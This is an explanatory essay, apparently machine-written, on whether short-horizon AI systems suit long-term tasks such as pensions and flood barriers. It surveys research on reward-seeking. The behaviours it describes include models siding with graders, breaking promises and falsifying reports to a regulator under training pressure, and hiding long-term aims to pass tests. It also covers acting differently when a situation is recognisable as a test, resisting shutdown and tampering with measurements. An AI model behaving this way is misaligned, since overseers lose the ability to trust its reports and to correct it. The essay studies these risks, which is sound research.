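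The two motives should lead to different behavior once the project ends. Suppose the town cancels the barrier and gives the system an unrelated job, such as drafting a school budget. Inflating the estimate of flood damage to classrooms would help revive the project. A system that had made the barrier its own goal would have a reason to do this, while one that wanted good scores would have no further interest in the barrier. The tester should compare the system's draft with one from a copy that never worked on the barrier, because the system might sincerely have learned that the classrooms are at risk.

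Carlsmith also suspects that training on longer episodes makes long-term goals somewhat more likely, because it gives a model more practice at thinking about distant consequences. But training on month-long episodes doesn't directly pressure a model to care about the next century, and Carlsmith calls parts of this intuition hazy. I think this is a modest reason to prefer short episodes and a weak reason to avoid the far-sighted assessments that make the advice useful.

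Training can work against long-term aims if it includes situations in which pursuing them lowers the model's reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* gives the example of several copies of a model working on shared code, each scored on its own part. A copy that cares about the others' scores will spend effort helping them and score lower itself. According to the essay, current training contains few such situations, and adding more could either make the model care only about its current episode or teach it to hide its wider aims until training ends.

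The essay's rough estimates for reward-seeking models in the near future are 55% for those that care only about the current episode, 25% for those that care about later episodes and hide it, and 20% for those that care about later episodes openly. These are one team's judgements, and they cover only models that already want reward for its own sake. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a system has the short horizon its builder intended.

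### Incentives from far away

A system could also have exactly the intended motive and still respond to the distant future. Mallen raised this possibility in the February 2026 essay *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* A reward-seeker wants a high score for what it is doing now, and its developers assume that they will soon provide that score. But the motive doesn't specify who provides the score or when. If the system expected someone to reward its past behaviour years later, it could start acting now to please whoever might have that power. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* calls this trait remote influenceability, meaning responsiveness to a distant party that can credibly advance a system's reward, and warns that such a system would behave like one with hidden long-term aims.

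A larger promised reward can sway the system even when it is less likely to be delivered. The adviser described earlier can score 221 for the client's better plan or 206 for the plan that keeps it in work. Suppose an outsider promises to go back one day and change the 206 to 10,000. The system should take the offer if it thinks the promise has more than about a 0.15% chance of coming true. If it believes that no score can ever exceed 300, the chance has to be above about 16%. A cap on rewards therefore helps here, as it does with discounting, as long as the system believes the cap will hold.

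How much a builder should worry depends on what a trained system treats as "reward". A promise of reward in 2050 matters only if the system counts any number that anyone ever attaches to the action, rather than just the number that the developers' own program records this afternoon. Training barely distinguishes between these two interpretations, since no reward from 2050 has ever reached a training run. A tester can probe the difference by adding promises of later re-scoring to the two plans above, from the developer, a stranger and a future AI system, and checking whether any of them changes the recommendation.

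### Measuring reward-seeking

All these tests put the incentive into the question, where a capable model may recognize that it is there as a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research describe a case in which GPT-5.5 saw that the grader and the user preferred different styles of code, concluded that this was a test, and chose the user's style. It may have written what it thought the testers wanted to see.

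In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), the source of the o3 results mentioned earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues try to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They train it further on invented articles, news reports and textbook passages that treat some fact about the grader as common knowledge. The test question itself then mentions no incentive.

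One invented belief would not be enough. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, it may use more of them simply because it has just read so much about them. It may also assume that users like them too. This is why the researchers compare two copies with opposite beliefs. In copy 1, the grader prefers comprehensions and a rival authority prefers ordinary loops, and in copy 2 the reverse. Their measure is

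grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in copy 1) − (rate of comprehensions in copy 2)

Both copies have read about comprehensions equally often, so the influence of that reading should cancel out. A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader against the rival. The rivals were the user, OpenAI's leadership and an imaginary European law, which served as a control.

The trend reported earlier, in which o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, comes from averaging such gaps over 14 coding evaluations and three style features. Each average uses roughly 25,000 samples.

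The researchers also tested behavior more serious than coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish without the tool.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
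| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, whether the model kept its promises depended largely on what it expected to score well. A second task, in which the model is worse off unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because both contained so much about honesty. This shows why the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

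Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. Another copy, which Redwood Research had separately trained to hack its rewards, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. The method can therefore rank models sensibly, at least when the differences are large and the tasks are simple.

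Counting reward hacks is no substitute for this measurement. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that seeks reward but doesn't hack. It could make its program pass by writing the expected answers into it, but holds back because a grader would probably notice. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by driving a boat in circles to collect points, even though it had no concept of reward.

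A large grader gap isn't necessarily a bad sign for a short-horizon design, because System B is supposed to follow its overseer's score. A system that follows the score now to protect some later aim, such as staying in use, would be worrying, but it would show the same gap. The experiment could be adapted to tell the two apart. One copy of an adviser would learn from invented documents that high-scoring advisers stay in service for ten years, and the other would learn that every adviser retires after one session whatever its score. If the two copies gave different advice on the same pension, the system's own future would be influencing its recommendations.

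### What a passed test supports

A passed test is evidence against long-term aims only to the extent that a system with such aims would have failed it. To illustrate, we can start from the essay's estimates of 55%, 25% and 20% and use invented pass rates of 95% for models that care only about the current episode, 90% for models that hide wider aims, and 30% for models that are open about them.

| | Before the test | After a pass |
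|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the current episode | 55% | 65% |
| Cares about later episodes and hides it | 25% | 28% |
| Cares about later episodes openly | 20% | 7% |

Passing a test for short-sightedness mostly rules out models that have long-term aims and don't hide them. Among the models that remain, the share with hidden aims is slightly higher, and more tests of the same kind would not lower it much.

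Hiding is hardest when a system can't tell a test from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an agent that faces a series of tests and, if it passes, the same choice in a real task, with no memory of what came before. As a simple case, suppose there are nine tests and the owner deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. Because the agent can't tell the tests from the real task, it must misbehave with the same probability q in each, so its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving in the real task is q(1 − q)⁹. This chance is highest at q = 0.1, where the agent is deployed 39% of the time and misbehaves in the real task about 4% of the time. An agent that can recognize the real task can behave well in all nine tests and then misbehave in the real task every time.

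Realistic tests have a drawback when used with the button, though. An agent that can't tell where it is will be uncertain about time, and that uncertainty may lead even a short-sighted agent to refrain from pressing. A builder therefore needs artificial tests that state the step number to measure the horizon, as well as realistic tests to check whether the behaviour holds up when nothing marks the occasion as a test.

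Training a system until it passes a test makes the pass less informative. If the system seeks reward, such training may teach it only what graders want in situations that resemble the test. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, since a model may think about graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in ordinary conversation. A clean result on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about the system's pension advice. The tester should ask the kinds of questions the client would ask and keep some test cases out of training.

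The number of test runs limits what even a genuine pass can show. If a system behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. An investment with monthly decisions for ten years involves 120 decisions, and at a 1% failure rate there is a 70% chance that at least one goes wrong. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.04% per decision, and supporting that figure would take roughly 7,000 runs without a failure.

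The system's motive may also change after the tests. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* argues that a system which cares only about the current episode could drift towards caring about later ones, for instance through notes left by earlier runs, because small steps in that direction don't reduce its current reward. A town that hands its barrier from one run to the next each year should therefore repeat the tests at every handover, on a copy that has already read the brief and the log.

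## Deciding whether a short-horizon system is good enough

A system that passes every test for short-sightedness may still be the wrong choice for a long investment. A client or a town also needs to know how the system's work compares with what a system with long-term goals, or a group of human experts, could offer. Carlsmith argues that a system that optimizes only for immediate reward can do very ambitious long-term work, as long as someone can tell its good proposals from its bad ones.

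### A billion dollars by the end of next year

In Carlsmith's example, a person wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes a plan and then suggests further steps as circumstances change. It optimizes only for the reward the person gives right after each suggestion. If the person can recognize good next steps without being able to invent them, the system's best way to earn reward may be to suggest steps that lead to the money.

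One objection is that some superhuman mind must have been aiming at the billion dollars, and that it poses all the usual dangers. Carlsmith replies that the system plans for the future only in the ways that the person immediately rewards with high scores, and only to get those scores. Its suggestions reach a year ahead, but its own goal gives it no reason to seek power over what happens then.

For this to work, the system must be able to find a workable plan. If it lacks the business sense to do so, a longer optimization horizon alone wouldn't provide it.

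The system must also pursue only the immediate reward, which a builder can test but not confirm, and it must be unable to seize control of the reward process. That last condition gets harder to guarantee as systems become more capable, and a system would have to be very capable to make a billion dollars in a year.

Finally, the person must be able to recognize good steps, including whether they are legal and ethical. The rarer good plans are, the more reliable the person's judgement must be. Suppose the person approves every plan that would work and wrongly approves 1% of those that wouldn't. If one plan in ten would work, about 92% of the approved plans would work. If only one in a thousand would, that falls to about 9%, and a system that searches for plans the person will approve will mostly find ones that merely look good.

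Carlsmith makes a related distinction between narrow and broad outcomes. A company making a billion dollars by the end of next year is a narrow outcome, while drinking water not being poisoned next year is a much broader one. A comfortable retirement is fairly broad for someone with a steady income, because many ordinary savings plans lead to it. An overseer could therefore be good enough for a pension plan but nowhere near good enough for a plan to make the billion dollars.

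Repeated decisions make the task harder. A person who has a 98% chance of judging each weekly suggestion correctly has only a 35% chance of judging all 52 correctly over a year, so the plan must tolerate a mistake or two.

Carlsmith lists four grounds for remaining pessimistic:

1. **Some tasks may be too hard to check.** The example comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that making AI safe may require something like steerable nanotechnology. People might be unable to judge a design for that, let alone produce one.
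2. **Builders may be unable to make a system with only short-term goals.** They may have too little control over the goals that training produces.
3. **Someone could turn the system into a dangerous long-term planner.** For example, a simple program could keep asking it for the next step towards a distant goal and carry out every answer unchecked. Carlsmith shares this worry, but notes that being easy to misuse is different from having dangerous goals.
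4. **The method may not be competitive.** Training a system directly on long-term results might work better.

Carlsmith considers all four concerns fair, but still thinks short-horizon systems can sometimes do superhuman long-term work much more safely than systems with long-term goals. For pensions and flood defences, the second and third concerns are reasons to test and supervise the system whatever the task. How much the first and fourth matter depends heavily on the investment.

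### Who has to predict the results?

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training makes it much harder to produce a capable agent and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the method.

Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but in short-sighted training, the overseer must judge the email immediately. Ngo thinks this requires an overseer who is more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a large margin. He thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had needed to understand the merits of each move instead of just checking who won.

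Shah replies that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. Leaving the prediction to the agent would mean trusting it to choose what people consider good. Ngo accepts that plans lasting years or decades require some prediction under any training method. He thinks his objection applies less to systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories.

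The objection therefore matters least for advice about a pension or a century of flood defence, because nobody can see the real result in time to train on it. It matters much more for an agent that writes code or runs laboratory equipment, where useful results may arrive within minutes or weeks and refusing to train on them could be a real loss.

Shah suggests building the more intelligent overseer partly out of AI. In *debate*, two AI models argue in front of a judge. The judge and one model together can oversee the other, and may be more capable than a person or a single model. Such an overseer would be too slow for everyday work, so it would train a faster agent to do it. Shah concedes that short-sighted training offers little or no advantage if the agent is meant to become more capable than its overseer.

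### Learning from later results

Ngo next objects that later results can't correct an earlier score. People judge a speech better after seeing the audience's reaction, and a business idea better after somebody has tried it. The assessor's correction on the town's steel gate likewise came too late to affect the decision to build it.

Shah suggests letting the agent finish a series of actions, then scoring each one separately after seeing what happened. Ngo calls this "semi-myopia" and points out that if ten actions together trick the overseer into admiring the result, the overseer will approve all ten, and training will reinforce them much as ordinary training would. Shah agrees that an overseer who is worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before scoring.

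### Turning approval into reward

Ngo also argues that approval and reward are interchangeable. Let M(s,a) be the approval score for taking action a in situation s, which leads to a new situation s′. A builder can convert approval into a reward with the formula

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum is the highest approval score for any next action a′. An agent that adds up these rewards over the long run has the same best behaviour as an agent that looks only at its current approval score.

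The formula comes from the way an ordinary agent values actions. The long-run value of an action, Q(s,a), is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Replacing Q with M and solving for R gives Ngo's formula.

For the town's project, the conversion turns the approval scores back into the project's ordinary cash flow. The project costs 10 a year for nine years and pays 200 in year ten, without discounting. In year one, approval for paying is 110, because the town spends 10 and then has a project worth 120. In year two, approval for paying is 120. The converted reward for year one is therefore 110 − 120 = −10, which is that year's payment. In year ten, approval is 200 and nothing comes afterwards, so the reward is 200.

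Ngo concludes that a builder might as well use rewards, which the overseer can correct later. He adds that short-sighted training doesn't prevent long-term planning, because an agent has to think about distant consequences to do well under either method.

Shah objects that the conversion throws away useful work. An agent given an approval of 110 learns immediately that paying is a good idea, while an agent given a reward of −10 has to learn over ten years that the payment was worthwhile. Ngo agrees that short-sighted training would work better than training on merely converted rewards, and that the advantage would have to come from later corrections.

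Another participant in the discussion objected that random scores for actions can be converted into rewards too, yet nobody would expect an agent that acts at random to seek power. The mathematics shows that the two methods can lead to the same best behaviour, but it doesn't show which mistakes real overseers will make with each.

Ngo also notes that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its scores. An agent that adds up rewards has a reason to work towards situations where it can raise them, while a short-sighted agent benefits from tampering only if it is already in such a situation. Ngo expects this difference to matter little in practice, because an agent is unlikely to discover by accident how to alter its training program.

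### Which mistakes are worse?

Shah thinks the main benefit of approval is that small errors in it are unlikely to encourage a catastrophe, while small errors in a reward can. Shah points out that a person scoring each of the racing boat's moves would not have approved of it going in circles.

Ngo responds with the example of an overseer who approves of whatever will lead to the most berries. If gaining power would lead to more berries, an accurate overseer will approve of that too. Shah replies that an overseer who saw an agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo thinks that someone who sets rewards could also notice the attempt and penalize it.

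Ngo also doubts that a short horizon prevents manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may persuade the overseer. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, Ngo thinks they are probably also too vague for rewarding an agent that makes the right bolts for a rocket months in advance. Agreeing on the rocket's design first can weaken this argument, because the overseer can then check the bolts against a drawing without predicting the rest of the project.

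Both researchers think that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking, and that approval would be a serious handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. They also agree that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to judge actions by their consequences.

They disagree mainly over whether people can judge actions without predicting the results. Shah thinks people often do. For example, most people don't predict the results before they reject killing one person to give organs to five others. Similarly, an overseer can reject a pension plan because it hides its fees, without forecasting the market. This kind of judgement helps rule out bad plans, but it is less helpful for choosing between two honest funds.

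MONA's later experiments support Shah's view for short tasks, since one-step training eliminated hacks that ordinary training produced. They don't show how much performance a builder would lose by using one-step training on a project lasting years.

### People with AI advisers against an AI chief executive

The loss from using a short-horizon system would be small if very capable AI systems had little advantage in long-term planning. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that people with short-term AI assistants could keep up with AI systems that make their own long-term plans.

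They count work as short-term if people can evaluate it on its own merits when it is finished. A bridge may stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. A bridge design therefore has a long horizon of concern without requiring a long optimization horizon. They count a company's strategy as long-term work because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

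Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the human executive can understand and evaluate. In the second, the AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess sacrifice that can be justified only by examining a huge number of possible replies, and the firm's owners would have to trust it blindly.

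Barak and Edelman expect such strategies to bring little benefit outside games. In weather forecasting, for example, sophisticated models have a large advantage over simple ones for the next few days but lose it at longer ranges. Barak and Edelman also think training on distant results is difficult. For example, if each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent will reach a reward 50 steps away about once in 200 attempts, and one 100 steps away about once in 38,000.

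Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. On Swedish army tests, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that processing information quickly matters less in jobs with longer horizons.

Critics replied that executives also need experience and abilities that the tests don't measure, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. High pay may even suggest that an executive's ability matters a great deal. Another reply was that people differ from one another far less than possible AI systems do, so comparing doctors and executives may reveal nothing about a far more capable planner. One of the authors agreed that they couldn't rule this out.

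Commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay identified two further gaps. One pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match. Another objected to treating science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but its usefulness wasn't obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. An overseer who judged each paper separately might have ended that programme too early.

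A longer reply describes how correcting mistakes can lengthen a system's horizon. Suppose a town scores an agent on each year's inspection and discovers after five years that it has been hiding cracks. The town adds this case to the training data as something to avoid. The agent may learn not to hide cracks, or it may learn not to hide anything the town would find within five years, which gives it a reason to care about the next five years. The critic estimated a roughly 40% chance that AI systems' tampering with measurements would become a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

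One author answered that companies would give different jobs to separate systems, each with its own clear measure of success, and might stop training a system once it was in use. The critic compared this to people who know nothing about software supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. Such supervision might work if the gap in expertise is small, but people usually trust experts for their records over many years.

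Barak and Edelman's argument is most convincing when nobody can predict the future well. Even a brilliant planner probably can't say which shares will do best in forty years, so a saver loses little by choosing a diversified fund that an overseer can understand. The argument is less convincing in research, where one unusual idea can be worth more than all the others.

### Work that has to be far-sighted

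*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2021) proposes a system that cares only about its next action. Hubinger's example is a system that tries to act as an idealized group of people would after consulting copies of themselves. In the comments, Yudkowsky objects that a task can require long-term thinking no matter how the builder describes the system.

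Yudkowsky asked how such a system could design microscopic machines that do something useful over hours and days. Anything that produces a working design has to deal with those later effects, even if each of its parts is short-sighted. evhub agreed that the system would have to reason about distant consequences, but said it would do so only to choose the action that best matched the group's action.

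The commenter dxu, trying to speak for Yudkowsky's position, said the system might copy the group either too poorly to be useful or well enough to reproduce whatever was dangerous about it. evhub answered that builders should choose something to copy that wouldn't deceive them. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make accurate enough copies in time, and expected the errors to become lethal once many imperfect copies did a vast amount of work.

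The same problem arises when an overseer's approval replaces imitation. The far-sightedness must come from a source the builder can trust. A team of engineers with a good record could be that source for a flood barrier, but there may be no such source for a machine that no engineer understands.

In a 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which kinds of work are easiest to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof. Science is harder to check because people have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky added that a scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments that distinguish between them, which means choosing actions for their consequences. Analysing data that someone else collected falls somewhere in between.

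Yudkowsky is looking for a single act powerful enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world, and he sees none that uses only the safer abilities. He doesn't claim that every task is impossible to check, and a pension or a flood barrier doesn't have to meet that standard. For ordinary investments, his objection applies mainly where the system must go beyond what its overseers can evaluate.

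Yudkowsky also thinks the number of attempts matters. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says he considers none of the difficulties he describes impossible to solve given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Pension savers can adjust their contributions every year, but a town that puts its main barrier in the wrong place may not get a second attempt.

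### Refusing distant harm and pursuing distant goals

There is also a case for giving the system itself some concern for the long term. Developers already want some, as Carlsmith's earlier example of the delayed bomb shows, and they wouldn't accept a system that completed a short task in a way that poisoned drinking water a century later.

An overseer can count such harms in the immediate score, and Carlsmith suggests that people could prevent some of them by thinking through the effects of a system's proposals themselves. This works only if the overseer knows about the harm. Suppose a system designing a flood barrier predicts that a cheap sealant will contaminate the groundwater in thirty years, but the town's engineers don't know this. If the system optimizes only for today's approval, it has a reason to recommend the sealant.

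A builder can address this by training the system to refuse to cause distant harm, without giving it a distant goal. Such a system rejects any plan that would contaminate the groundwater, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest immediate score. A system with the goal of clean groundwater would instead pursue it by whatever means work best, and might falsify a report to stop another town from using the sealant.

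The two also respond differently to shutdown. A system that only refuses to cause harm has no reason to resist, because it can't contaminate anything once it is off, but one with the goal of keeping the groundwater clean may have a reason to stay on and protect it.

The distinction is less clear when doing nothing is also harmful. If a system controls the barrier's gates during a storm, leaving them open could flood the town, so refusing to act isn't a safe default. A builder should specify in advance what the system must do in such cases and let people take over. Or the builder can keep the system in an advisory role, where refusing is much less likely to cause harm.

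Rules also have drawbacks. Yudkowsky told Ngo that an effective rulebook for achieving a goal would need an unmanageable number of entries because the world is so complicated. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who was following their conversation, thought people were right to accept some loss of competence because rule-followers are easier to understand and trust. A few firm limits combined with an overseer's judgement may provide much of that benefit without trying to cover every situation.

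Carlsmith warns that training models to avoid distant harm may push them towards long-term goals. A builder can test for this by telling the system that another town plans to use the same sealant. The system should refuse to recommend the sealant in its own design, but it shouldn't manipulate anyone or exceed its authority to stop the other town.

### Four questions for a particular investment

The choice of system depends on whether people can check its steps and reverse its errors, how surprising the best plan would be, and how much performance the client can give up.

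| Question | A short-horizon system is good enough if | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Can people check the steps? | An overseer can judge each proposal before its results arrive | Use smaller steps, or let people do that part of the work |
| Can people reverse errors? | Regular reviews will catch a bad step while it is cheap to undo | Require human approval for permanent steps and pay to keep later options open |
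| How surprising would the best plan be? | Experts would see its merits once someone explained it | Try longer episodes in simulations or small, reversible trials |
| How much loss of performance is acceptable? | A plan somewhat worse than the best one would still meet the goal | Find out which part of the work causes the loss and lengthen the horizon only there |

People should first ask whether they can check the system's steps and reverse its errors, because the answers determine whether a mistake can do lasting damage. If nobody can do either, a system with long-term goals is not a good substitute, because people couldn't check its work either and it would have more reason to resist correction. They should make the decision themselves, or wait until they can test it on a smaller scale.

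| | Pension | Ten-year research programme | Century of flood defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking steps** | Mostly easy | Easy for experiments, hard for the overall direction | Easy for engineering, hard for the distant climate |
| **Reversing errors** | Usually possible, though lost years of saving are costly | Possible for most projects | Difficult once construction starts |
| **Surprise** | Low | High | Usually low |
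| **Acceptable loss** | Small | Potentially large for routine work, small for rare breakthroughs | Some extra cost, but little loss of safety |
| **Choice** | Short-horizon adviser with yearly reviews | Short-horizon assistants, with people choosing the direction | Short-horizon adviser, with people approving permanent steps |

A short-horizon adviser suits a pension well. The financial advice study found that current models already get the broad questions right, and automatic rebalancing can fix one of their main weaknesses. But small losses add up, and savings that grow by 4.8% a year instead of 5% will be about 7% smaller after forty years. The client should therefore compare the adviser's plan with a cheap standard fund.

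In a research programme, short-horizon systems can analyse data, check code and suggest the next experiment, but letting their overseer choose every project could mean missing valuable ones. Suppose the overseer accepts 100 projects worth 1 each and rejects another 100, of which 10 would be worth 9 each and the rest nothing. The rejected projects contain nearly half of the total value, but 20 of them picked at random would yield only 18 on average, while 20 accepted projects would yield 20. If a specialist can pick successful projects from the rejected group at twice the rate of chance, 20 picks would yield 36 on average. The programme should therefore reserve some money for unpopular ideas if it has people with a record of spotting good ones.

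For flood defence, the town should use the system for designs and cost estimates that engineers can test before construction. It should also pay for a barrier that can be changed later, if the price is reasonable. Suppose stronger foundations cost an extra 10 now and would let the town raise the barrier later for 20. With ordinary foundations, the town would have to replace the barrier for 80. The stronger foundations are worth buying if the chance of needing a higher barrier is above about 17%. The overseer then doesn't have to predict the sea level a century ahead, because the town can decide on the extra height when it has better evidence.
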